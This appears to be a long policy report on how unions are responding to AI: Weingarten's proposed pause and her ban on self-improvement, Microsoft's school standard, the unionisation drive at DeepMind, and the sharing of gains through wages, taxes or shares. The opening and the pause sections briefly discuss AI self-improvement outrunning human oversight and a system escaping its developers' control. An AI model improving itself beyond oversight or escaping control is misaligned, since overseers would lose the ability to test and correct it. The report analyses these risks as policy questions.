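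She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, which she defines as AI systems independently improving their own capabilities in ways that could outrun human oversight. A model that is good at AI research would find a better way to train models and write the code, producing a model that is a better researcher. That model would find the next improvement sooner, and the cycle would repeat. People might have less and less time to test each version before the next one replaced it, and a dangerous flaw in one version could carry over into its successors.

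The word "independently" in her definition is hard to apply. Suppose a developer's model proposes 300 changes a day to the code that trains its successor, and an engineer approves each one. A human is still in control if the engineer understands the changes. But if the engineer approves them all after a glance, the approval is no more a real check than a manager's signature on an automated dismissal. The company could still deny that the model was improving itself independently, so a law would need to specify what the engineer must check.

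In June 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a milder rule, which the Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of SB 813. He wanted outside experts to test powerful models for several dangers, including automated AI research, and the government to block the release of any model that failed. Weingarten would forbid self-improvement altogether and gave no condition for lifting the ban.

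The table compares her proposal with two others that have union support.

| | Sanders's data centre bill | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Weingarten's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Building and expanding data centres | Developing superintelligence | Developing and deploying frontier AI with potentially catastrophic risks |
| What would end it | National safeguards on safety, workers' gains, prices and the environment | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Enforceable, independently verified safeguards |
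| Models in existing data centres | Could continue | Could continue, short of superintelligence | Would stop if risky enough |
| Labour support | National Nurses United, university professors | AFT, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute ("the spirit") | The AFT's president |

Weingarten's conditions would be easier to meet than those in Sanders's bill, because they concern only safety. The scope of her proposed pause is less clear, because she didn't say how much risk makes a system "potentially catastrophic" or who would judge it. The pause could cover every leading developer's next model or only a few experimental systems.

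She probably didn't intend "deployment" to include withdrawing models that teachers already use, though the word could mean that. She wrote that she wasn't asking anyone to abandon AI or to walk away from technology companies that accept binding safeguards, and she praised AI that helps a teacher teach or a nurse care for a patient.

Her proposal would let electricians keep building data centres, so the building trades may find it easier to tolerate than a moratorium. But companies that had to stop training new models would probably order fewer data centres, which would leave the trades with less work.

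A sudden pause could also burst the AI bubble that the AFT's September letter to the Treasury secretary described as a threat to members' pensions (AFT, 2026). Weingarten could reply that a smaller crash now is better than a larger one later, but a pension trustee might want estimates to support that claim.

### Whose position the pause is

The AFT has 1.875 million members, but the call for a pause is so far its president's own. Weingarten published it in her newsletter and wrote "I am calling", but used "our union" and "we" in the same article to describe the union's school standard and its letter to the Treasury. She did not present the pause as a decision of the AFT's convention or executive council, which set the union's policy. By contrast, the AFL-CIO and the public employees' union AFSCME adopted their positions on data centres by votes of convention delegates.

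A union president can attract attention on their own, but a resolution would give the AFT's staff and local branches a reason to lobby for a pause and to ask candidates about it. It would also show whether teachers and nurses support the idea once they have heard its drawbacks.

The call seems to have drawn no public response from other union leaders in its first few days. Several of the largest American unions have yet to take a clear position on catastrophic risk. The Teamsters, the IBEW, the UAW, AFSCME and the NEA are not among the unions named by SB 1047's sponsors, on either SB 53 list, or among the supporters named at the declaration's launch. The Teamsters and the IBEW have campaigned hard on driverless vehicles and data centres, so they are clearly willing to lobby on AI. Fain and Pringle appeared with Sanders in April, but that event did not commit them to any policy on frontier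 models.

These unions may see little reason to get involved. A Teamster can expect a contract or a state law to protect a driver's job, while preventing a catastrophe would benefit everyone, whether or not the union had spent money on it. Outside the United States, the Australian Council of Trade Unions has gone further than most by asking for AI developers to be licensed.

### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

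Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would drive AI companies out of California and cede America's lead to China. Wiener replied that the bill covered any large developer doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Amodei called the threats to leave "just theater", according to The Verge. Both are good replies to the warning about companies leaving California, but they don't address the warning about China.

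The omission wasn't serious for SB 1047, because safety plans and tests would have slowed developers only a little. The objection is much stronger against a pause, because a pause is meant to stop the leading companies and foreign rivals could carry on. Weingarten answers that governments cannot let "competition among nations or corporations" become an excuse for failing to protect the public. Shuler questioned the premise in April, referring to "this race that everybody seems to think we're in".

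Weingarten's reply is strongest on loss of control, the danger she emphasises most. Building a system first is no advantage if it would escape its developers' control. Her reply is weaker if a rival government could build a powerful system, keep it under control and use it against other countries. In that case, an American pause would give up some security for safety that depended on the rival's restraint.

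The export ban in Sanders's bill only partly answers the objection. It would slow countries that rely on American hardware, but countries that can make their own chips could continue. An international agreement would answer the objection more fully, and it would have to include China.

### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Any such agreement, and even a purely American pause, would depend on being able to detect violations. The largest training runs are difficult to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. California already uses computing power to decide which developers SB 53 covers, and inspectors could use a similar threshold to define which training runs must stop.

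Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, however. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto concluded that computing thresholds work best as a first filter, to identify developers who need a closer look. A ban on self-improvement would be even harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to know what a company's models were doing inside its research teams.

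Weingarten proposes independent verification, "as we already require of AI companies that serve our schools". The comparison shows that companies will accept outside checks when a customer insists on them, but it is less useful as a guide to enforcing a pause. A company that wants to sell to schools has good reason to show a certifier how it handles pupils' data, whereas a developer secretly breaking a pause would try to keep inspectors away.

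The organisations that would do the checking are also at an early stage. Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate independent verifiers, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and developers will be free to ignore those verifiers. If a pause could end only after verifiers like these had approved every developer's safeguards, it could easily last for years.

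## Partnerships with AI companies and unions among their workers

A contract can bind an AI company without a new law, so some unions have gone to the companies directly. Microsoft has promised not to fight unions and has accepted the American Federation of Teachers' rules on AI in schools. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to form a union, largely because they object to military uses of the models they build.

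### Microsoft's promise to stay neutral

American employers often campaign hard against a union before their staff vote on it. In June 2022 Microsoft agreed that managers at Activision Blizzard, a games company it was trying to buy, would stay neutral on unionisation. The Communications Workers of America, a union that organises game workers, had criticised the purchase. Microsoft also promised that staff could talk freely to organisers and that a quick, confidential process would determine whether they wanted a union. An arbitrator would settle disputes. The union then told regulators that it supported the purchase.

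Microsoft has largely kept this promise. In January 2023 it recognised a union of about 300 game testers at ZeniMax, a games company it already owned. About 600 testers at Activision followed in March 2024, and more than 500 developers of *World of Warcraft* that July. The ZeniMax testers won a clause that requires the company to tell the union when AI may affect their work, and to bargain if the union asks. But their first full contract took until 2025, because neutrality makes it easier to form a union but does not oblige the company to agree to anything afterwards. These workers make games, so their unions have no say over Microsoft's AI models.

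In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced a broader partnership. Microsoft would teach union leaders and members about AI, let workers give feedback to its developers, and offer a neutrality framework to the federation's member unions. The AFL-CIO would supply workers' expertise, and the two would promote public policy on training and skills.

The neutrality framework has had clearer results than the plan to involve workers in designing AI, which has not led to any well-known product change. The partnership also did not protect workers from layoffs. According to the World Socialist Web Site, Microsoft cut 9,000 jobs in 2025 a week before it announced Elevate, a programme of AI training and donations in which the AFL-CIO and the AFT are its labour partners.

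The partnership has not made the two sides allies on legislation either. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, objected to California's SB 947, the bill the federation wanted most. This suggests that the federation kept its freedom to disagree, but also that the partnership did not win the industry's support for the bill.

### Who pays for the teachers' academy

The AFT and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, launched the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025. The academy aims to train 400,000 educators over five years, at a cost of $23 million. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000. The budget is less than $60 per educator, so most of them can expect no more than a short course.

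The companies supply products as well as money. OpenAI offers the academy early access to its education tools, credits for building classroom software, and help connecting AI tools to schools' systems. Microsoft's grant is part of Elevate, a $4 billion program that also gives every school district in Washington state free access to Microsoft's Copilot AI tools, according to Fortune (2025).

The unions have at least formal control of the courses, which cover safety and privacy as well as AI skills. They own the intellectual property, so they could keep using a course if its funder withdrew. In Sparks (2026), *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, AFT president Randi Weingarten says the companies have "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. She is assessing her own project, though, and a company can benefit without changing the lessons, because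 a teacher who learns to plan lessons with Copilot will probably keep using it.

### What Microsoft agreed to in the school standard

On September 9, 2026, Weingarten, Michael Mulgrew of the New York branch and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a safety and privacy standard for AI in schools. The formal agreement is between Microsoft and the academy. Microsoft was the only company to sign at the launch, according to K-12 Dive, though Weingarten hoped OpenAI and Anthropic would follow. Education Week (2026) reported that she was still negotiating with both. Four months earlier, she had said companies were slow to accept the academy's standards because they would have to change their products.

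The main commitments, as the AFT and Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describe them, are these:

- **Data.** The company may not train AI on students' data or sell it, and may keep it only as long as necessary. Schools control how the company uses the data and when it erases them.
- **Decisions.** AI may not make decisions without human oversight, and the company may not track students.
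- **Explanations.** Parents and educators can get plain-language answers about how a tool works.
- **Breaches.** The company must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it doesn't fix a violation, the school's use of the AI is paused or ended.
- **Changes.** Schools receive notice of important new features, decide whether to accept them, and can take their data to another provider.

These terms protect pupils whose schools use Microsoft software only if their district requests them. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires companies that sign it to create a simple process for making that request. Since November 1, districts have been able to add the terms to an existing Microsoft contract without renegotiating the rest. If a district then found that Microsoft had trained a model on pupils' essays, it could cancel the contract and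 seek damages, Fortune (2026) reports. This makes the standard much stronger than a voluntary pledge in districts that request the terms.

It is less clear how much the certification adds. Weingarten calls the commitments "independently certified", while Microsoft says in its summary that providers "maintain certifications". Software companies usually get security certificates from private auditors they pay. These auditors can check who has access to pupils' records, but are not normally qualified to judge whether a chatbot is good for a ten-year-old. The right to damages is probably a better safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the company's choice of auditor.

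### Whether the money compromises the union

The World Socialist Web Site, which is generally hostile to union leaders, sees the academy and the standard as a way for Microsoft to reach customers. It objects that members had no vote on the agreement, which expires after two years. It also argues that the definitions exclude general-purpose products such as Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day. The text does limit the standard to "educational products", so this gap could be serious. A district would need to check that the terms cover the software its pupils use.

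The objection about expiry is weaker. Microsoft says the bans on training and selling are permanent and that its duties on deletion and breaches continue after a contract ends. Data the company collects under the standard should therefore stay protected even if the standard expires.

The critics mainly object that the academy negotiated with its own largest funder. A district that has adopted the terms can enforce them itself, so it doesn't need the academy to confront Microsoft. But the academy would have to negotiate any renewal with a company that provides more than half of its budget.

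Weingarten replies that the AFT approached the companies, and that the academy is independent and led by educators. Her best evidence is that she has since proposed limits on AI that would shrink the market for the academy's funders. In May 2026 she called for elementary schools to ban all AI that pupils use directly, such as digital tutors. She also wanted bans on companion chatbots for under-16s and on nearly all screen use below third grade, the year in which most American children turn nine. Older students would use AI only under a teacher's supervision. She later called for a pause on dangerous frontier development.

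The union's May plan also asks the federal government to develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers. That request is hard to reconcile with the claim that company money makes no difference. The sums are small for the union as a whole, at about $2.50 per member per year, and they don't seem to have kept it quiet on AI policy. But the academy is far more dependent on the money, and a bias towards the funders' tools would be hardest to notice in a course for teachers.

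### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A partnership gives a union access to a company's executives, whereas a union inside the company can call on the people who do the work. Few such unions exist in technology. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that 3.7% of American computing and mathematical workers are in a union, and attributes the industry's low membership partly to high pay and stock options.

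The campaign at Google DeepMind grew out of anger over military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed from its website a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

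In May, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British union, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 DeepMind staff in London. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the workers' main demands are that Google stop the Israeli and US militaries using its AI, restore its old commitment, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Gizmodo reports that they also want stronger protection for whistleblowers.

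The union said 98% supported the bid, but the voters were CWU members at DeepMind, who had already chosen to join a union. Google refused voluntary recognition and offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. If such talks fail, unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

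By December 1 the two sides were heading for a ballot of about 1,200 staff. The union needs a majority of the votes cast to win recognition, and organisers hope more than half the staff will vote.

A recent ballot at the games company Rockstar shows why the members' vote is a poor guide to the result. In November, its British staff voted by 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). DeepMind's staff have a different grievance, but a high turnout could hurt the union there too if the less committed employees prefer to deal with Google directly.

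Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, reports that the union Prospect can now speak to Google's employees across Britain. The deal covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and follows a similar one at Meta. Google said it signed to comply with the new Employment Rights Act. Prospect can hold meetings in the company's offices and recruit members, but Google has no duty to bargain with it.

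### What recognition would and would not cover

Even if the unions won clearly at DeepMind, Google would not have to discuss its military contracts with them. British law can compel an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, and the unions' formal request covered only those subjects. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside the scope of bargaining. The unions can still raise these subjects, and Google can agree to discuss them, but the arbitration committee cannot require it to.

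Some of the demands fit labour law better than others. A right to refuse certain projects is a term of employment, much like a nurse's right to refuse a procedure on grounds of conscience, whereas an independent ethics body or a ban on sales to a particular army concerns how Google runs its business. The union would have the best chance of winning the right to refuse, perhaps by accepting a smaller pay rise in return.

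Such a right would not necessarily stop a project, because Google could assign the work to someone else. It would matter most when few people have the needed skills, or when so many refuse that the company cannot staff the project.

### What a union could add to whistleblower law

British whistleblowing law protects a disclosure only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a specified failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral may have nothing to disclose that the law would protect.

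| | British whistleblower law | What a union could add |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A tribunal can compensate a worker whose disclosure qualified | Help from the start, and an outside appeal if the contract provides one |
| Company decisions | No right to take part | Bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and over other subjects if the company agrees |
| Refusing work | No general right to refuse lawful work | A lawful strike over terms of employment, after a ballot and notice |

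Google's contracts show the limits of relying on the law alone. Some DeepMind researchers had signed a clause banning them for life from criticising the company. British law overrides such a clause when it would block a protected disclosure, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that one employee told the Washington Post an unenforceable ban could still intimidate people. Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who later resigned, had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed.

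Google acted only after the clause became public. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union campaign, told the BBC that she had resigned over the company's military work and could not legally criticise it. Within two weeks Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, and removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts. Steinhorn reports that Google is now considering changing existing ones. This is the campaign's clearest gain so far, but two resignations and the publicity around them probably did more to achieve it than the request for recognition. A union could have challenged the clause for everyone without anyone having to resign.

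Protection from dismissal is valuable but slow. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 over protests against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). A union contract with a right to independent appeal would have given each of them a hearing, though those who disrupted an office might still have lost. Union membership does not guarantee protection either. Rockstar fired 31 union members in October 2025, and by late November 2026 a tribunal had yet to rule on whether the dismissals were unlawful. The company says it dismissed staff over disparaging comments on a chat server.

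Unions differ from whistleblowers, who can only warn others, mainly in their power to stop work. DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work that could significantly improve products such as Gemini. In Britain, a union can call a lawful strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must hold a ballot, and the dispute must be mainly about matters such as pay, duties or dismissals. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would therefore be much easier to defend in court than one against Google's contract with the Pentagon.

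Liguori argues that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need constant maintenance. Their staff have scarce skills, which gives them unusual power, and organisers say that DeepMind is very worried about people leaving. In 2018 Google abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. The employees had no recognised union. But existing models would keep running during a short strike, and DeepMind has about a dozen offices in North America and Europe that could take over some of the work. Some staff want to organise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

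A union at an AI laboratory wouldn't automatically support frontier safety. DeepMind's organisers have concentrated on weapons and surveillance, and one of them told Steinhorn that American researchers worry more about existential risk. A union must also represent members who disagree about both sets of concerns. If a government proposed to pause frontier development, the union might oppose the pause to protect its members' jobs and shares. The right to refuse a project would be useful whatever the union's official position, because a single researcher could use it to refuse an unsafe experiment.

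### TikTok's moderators in Britain

Content moderators decide whether a video breaks a platform's rules, and their decisions help train the software that does the same job. In August 2025 TikTok told several hundred trust and safety staff in London that their jobs were at risk. It planned to rely more on AI and to move work to other offices and outside contractors. The announcement came about a week before the moderators were due to vote on recognition of the CWU's technology branch, and the vote did not go ahead.

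The union accused TikTok of using the reorganisation to prevent union recognition. TikTok denied this and said it was reorganising its moderation worldwide. Former moderators began legal action, and the TUC helped organise an open letter from online safety campaigners asking MPs to investigate the cuts. The timing makes the union's suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove TikTok's motive, since the company was cutting moderation jobs in other countries too.

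The campaign by TikTok's moderators has not won union recognition or saved most of the jobs. The moderators lacked the scarce skills that protect DeepMind's researchers, and their employer had already found cheaper replacements. But the moderators' case for safety is arguably more concrete than the researchers', because moderators see which harmful videos the software misses.

### Data workers in Kenya

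Many of the people who label data for AI companies work for contractors in poorer countries. In Nairobi, employees of the outsourcing company Sama read descriptions of violence and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. Press reports in 2023 put their take-home pay at about $1.30 to $2 an hour. Workers described lasting psychological harm.

On May 1, 2023, more than 150 people who had worked for contractors on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. A separate group, the Data Labelers Association, began in 2025 and campaigns for fair pay, mental health care and proper contracts.

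Outsourcing makes it difficult for these workers to bargain. If they win a raise from the contractor, the technology company can move the work to another contractor or country. Whistleblowers face a similar difficulty, because the company that designed the task can say it never employed them. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues, and later sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta.

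The Kenyan workers have made more progress in court than in negotiations. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and not the moderators' employer. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could proceed, including one brought by about 185 moderators who had lost their jobs. The ruling did not decide whether Meta was liable. If the moderators win, AI developers could find it much harder to avoid responsibility for data workers by hiring them through another company.

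## Sharing the gains through wages, hours, taxes or ownership

Unions disagree about how fast AI should spread, but almost all want workers to receive more of the income it produces. They can negotiate with employers for higher pay and shorter hours, or ask governments for taxes, benefits and public shareholdings. Most put bargaining first, and want the state mainly to make bargaining easier and to support people who still lose their jobs.

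### Why unions put bargaining first

This preference is older than AI. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) describes how the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation that later merged into the AFL-CIO, responded to factory automation about 75 years ago. The federation wanted influence over how employers introduced machines, a share of the gains, and protection for workers who lost their jobs. It said it had never tried to halt technical progress.

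Bargaining can also start earlier than state help. A union that negotiates before an employer introduces an AI system may keep people in work, whereas most state benefits reach workers after they have lost their jobs. *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that "effects bargaining" also comes too late, because the union negotiates severance once the employer has decided to cut jobs. The article calls for workers to bargain for technology that makes their work more valuable.

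Unions also trust contracts more than legislatures, which can cut a benefit at the next budget. They have an institutional interest in contracts too, because a raise won in negotiations shows members what their dues pay for, while a government payment goes to everyone. That may lead unions to undervalue taxes and benefits.

A union can win a lot when AI greatly raises an employer's profit and the employer still needs its staff. In September 2025 SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips for AI systems, agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses and removed the cap on them. Tens of thousands of workers at its rival Samsung have since threatened to strike over AI. Call-centre staff are in a much weaker position, because the AI that raises their employer's profit also makes them easier to replace.

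### What West Coast dockworkers traded in 1960

The best-known American bargain over automation concerned the Pacific ports. In the 1950s crews there still loaded most cargo by hand. Over decades their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won rules that limited the weight of each load, set a minimum number of men per gang and sometimes made dockworkers handle the same cargo twice. The union's president, Harry Bridges, concluded that employers would eventually get around these rules, so the union should sell them while they were still worth something.

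In October 1960 the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. It let employers bring in new machines, lift heavier loads and use smaller gangs. In return they paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers. The fund guaranteed these men a minimum income if machines reduced their work. It also paid for early retirement. A man who retired at 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, more than many Americans then earned in a year.

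Older dockworkers did well, but employers gained more. As cargo handled per hour rose quickly, employers saved several times what they had paid. The union had agreed to a fixed sum before anyone knew how much the machines would save, so it had no claim on the rest of the savings. A share of the measured savings would have been harder to calculate, but it would have grown as the savings grew.

The agreement left out the "B-men", who were only partly registered. They got work after the fully registered men, often did the heaviest jobs in the ships' holds, and had no income guarantee. They could not vote on the deal because they weren't full union members. The agreement also gave nothing to casual workers, or to young people who lost the chance to become dockworkers because ports could shrink the workforce by not replacing men who retired.

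The income guarantee went largely unused because trade grew, partly from military cargo for the Vietnam War. Shipping containers then caused a new dispute, as companies moved cargo packing to inland warehouses where other workers did it. West Coast dockworkers struck for more than 130 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would do this work.

### The TUC's "digital dividend"

The TUC's *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) is one of the fullest union plans for sharing AI's gains. It treats collective bargaining as a key way to obtain what it calls a "digital dividend", whether as pay, shorter hours, better conditions or training. The TUC wants to add training, the organisation of work and new technology to the subjects on which the law can compel employers to bargain, and to extend industry-wide agreements beyond social care.

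The TUC's plan would also attach conditions to public money. The British public sector pays private technology suppliers about £14 billion a year. Every public contract would require suppliers to give unions access and recognition and to offer their workers decent terms. A company selling scheduling software to hospitals, for example, would have to let a union talk to its programmers. Two public investment bodies, the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, would favour companies that create good jobs.

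These conditions would work only on companies that need the money. The TUC acknowledges that a few large suppliers have enough market power to set their own terms. It wants public bodies to buy jointly so that a school doesn't have to negotiate alone with a large technology company.

The TUC also wants staff to elect a third of the board at companies with more than 250 employees. These directors would see automation plans early, but shareholders' representatives could still outvote them.

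The strategy lists taxes among the things to "progress next". The TUC would tax capital gains at the same rates as income, introduce wealth taxes, raise the surcharge on bank profits and consider tax incentives for technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the TUC's evidence to a committee of MPs, adds a reason for urgency by citing a 2026 study in which labour's share of income fell in European regions with more AI patents. This is suggestive, but patents show where companies invent AI, which may not be where employers use it to replace people.

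### American bills to strengthen bargaining

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the unions, is publishing a series of briefs with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. EPI's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from November 30, 2026, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win the protections they identify. Its main recommendation is the PRO Act, a bill unions have promoted for years.

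The PRO Act would fine employers that break labour law, ban compulsory anti-union meetings and send disputes over first contracts to arbitration. It would also end the ban on strikes and boycotts aimed at companies other than the strikers' own employer. Electricians could then lawfully pressure a data centre's customers, which they can now do mainly through politics.

Even if unions were stronger, employers might not have to discuss their decisions to automate with them. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* therefore suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

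Some public employees have won protections without new laws. In October 2026, city workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1% to authorise a strike, partly over AI. The city then agreed to a three-year contract that requires it to retrain or reassign staff, rather than lay them off, if automation puts their jobs at risk, according to Newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*. A private employer with cheaper rivals would be harder to persuade.

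The PRO Act is unlikely to pass soon. Democrats will hold at least 55 Senate seats in 2027, but most bills need 60 votes, as the law firm Jackson Lewis explains in *Potential NLRB and Labor Law Shifts After 2026 Midterms* (2026). The firm considers the Faster Labor Contracts Act more likely to pass. That bill has support from both parties and would set deadlines and require binding arbitration for first contracts.

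### The auto workers' 32-hour week

In 2023 Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), demanded a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay from Ford, General Motors and Stellantis. He argued that workers should receive some of the gains from technology as time off. After a six-week strike the union won raises of 25% over the life of the contract, but no cut in hours.

Fain then supported a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2024. It would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and bar employers from cutting pay to compensate. Employers could still ask for 40 hours, but they would have to pay at least time and a half for the last eight. A law would also cover the non-union car factories that compete with the UAW's employers. The union's contracts with the three companies expire in April 2028, which gives it another chance to bargain for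 a 32-hour week without a pay cut.

Shorter hours are harder to win at full pay. Volkswagen avoided about 30,000 layoffs in 1993 by cutting its German working week to 28.8 hours, but employees accepted lower annual pay. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won workers the right to a 28-hour week for up to two years, also for less pay. Workers, particularly parents, may still value such a deal, but it shares out the available work without giving them much of the productivity gain.

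### The "Big Tech tax"

In its May 2026 plan, the AFT called for limits on AI in schools and asked the federal government to tax major technology companies and spend the money on easing job disruption caused by AI. Weingarten said that AI was accelerating "the steepest upward transfer of wealth in modern history" and that these companies could afford the tax. Sparks reported that it was unclear whether only companies developing AI tools would pay.

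Two bills in Congress differ in what they would tax. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, Senator Mark Kelly's bill combines a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use and a 50% tax on excess profits. Three House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, would instead tax AI companies by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and raise the rate when unemployment rises.

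An advertising tax would raise money from companies such as Google and Meta even if their advertising displaced nobody. A token tax is tied more closely to AI use, but it would apply both to a chatbot that replaces a clerk and to one that helps a nurse write up her notes. Casar's rising rate would bring in more when more people need help, although unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI. A considerable advantage of all these taxes is that nobody has to prove why a particular worker lost a job.

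### Shuler's doubts about public stakes

President Trump has suggested that AI companies give shares to the federal government so that the public receives some of their returns, and some people on the left have proposed similar schemes. Shuler told Mueller that public equity had not "necessarily been our vision of how this economy can work better for working people". She added that Trump's schemes in other industries never seemed to materialise or benefit workers. She agreed with Mueller's suggestion that she cared more about how companies created the returns than about the returns themselves.

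Shuler's distrust of Trump would not apply to a fund run by a different government, and the AFL-CIO has taken no position on his earlier proposals in other industries. Her preference for changing how companies make money is better founded, because a government that owns shares in an AI company profits when the company sells more software for replacing staff, and may become less willing to regulate it. The payments could also be small. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would be worth $50 billion, or less than $150 for each American, and the government would have to sell the shares to pay that out.

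The TUC is more favourable, and wants British public investment bodies to take equity stakes instead of making loans, partly because shares give the public more control. Sweden's main union federation went much further in the 1970s, when its economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds controlled by unions. Their stakes would have grown until the funds controlled many companies. A Social Democratic government introduced a much weaker version in 1984, and a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s.

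### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work. Its best-known supporter in the American labour movement is Andy Stern, who led the Service Employees International Union until 2010. In his 2016 book *Raising the Floor*, he proposed $1,000 a month for working-age adults. He had come to doubt that unions had enough members to protect most people from automation by bargaining. The TUC's 2016 congress also backed the idea in principle, as an addition to public services. Supporters also argue that workers with a basic income can afford to refuse bad jobs or stay on strike for longer.

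Other unions object that governments could use the payment to excuse mass layoffs. Reiner Hoffmann, then head of Germany's DGB federation, compared it in 2018 to a bonus for taking people out of service. Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, published a 2019 report arguing that governments would do more good by spending the money on services such as health care and housing. The Common Dreams article dismisses a "small stipend" as defeatism because it accepts the loss of jobs as inevitable.

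Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3 trillion a year, yet each person's $12,000 a year would replace only a fifth of a $60,000 salary. But the payments would reach freelancers, carers and people who have never had a job, whom unions find hard to help. The TUC's 2025 strategy focuses on a narrower measure, better support for people who lose their jobs.

### Dividing a saving of $1.2 million

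Suppose a firm employs 100 people for 40 hours a week and pays each $60,000 a year. AI raises each worker's hourly output by 25%, but the firm's sales don't change. It now needs only 3,200 hours of work a week instead of 4,000. It can employ 80 people for 40 hours a week or 100 people for 32.

If the firm dismisses 20 people, it saves 20 × $60,000, or $1.2 million a year. If it keeps everyone on 32 hours at the same weekly pay, it saves nothing, and hourly pay rises by 25%. The table adds a 25% tax on the saving and a 5% public stake in it, assuming the government gives all the proceeds to the 20 displaced workers. The table ignores the cost of the AI system.

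| | People employed | Firm keeps | Each of the 20 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs only | 80 | $1.2 million | Nothing |
| Layoffs and a 25% tax | 80 | $900,000 | $15,000 |
| Layoffs and a 5% public stake | 80 | $1.14 million | $3,000 |
| 32-hour week at full pay | 100 | Nothing | $60,000 salary |

The tax replaces a quarter of each lost salary, and the stake replaces a twentieth. Even doubling the tax would leave displaced workers with half their former pay. These shortfalls help explain why unions would rather prevent the layoffs.

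However, the shorter week gives the firm little reason to buy more technology. The firm gains nothing from the technology it bought, and would lose money once the cost of the AI system is included. A union might therefore settle for 32 hours at 90% of the old weekly pay. Everyone would keep a job at $54,000, and the firm would save $600,000.

A public stake in the AI developer would capture even less of the money. If the firm paid the developer $200,000 a year and a fifth of that was profit, a 5% stake would bring in $2,000, or $100 for each displaced worker.

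Most of these results change if the firm sells more units, as the next table shows. The TUC accepts that the amount of work in an economy isn't fixed, and that job losses depend partly on whether cheaper production leads customers to buy more.

| Growth in sales | Workers needed at 40 hours | Hours if the firm keeps all 100 | Yield of the 25% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 32 | $300,000 |
| 10% | 88 | 35.2 | $180,000 |
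| 25% | 100 | 40 | Nothing |
| 40% | 112 | 40, with 12 new workers | Nothing |

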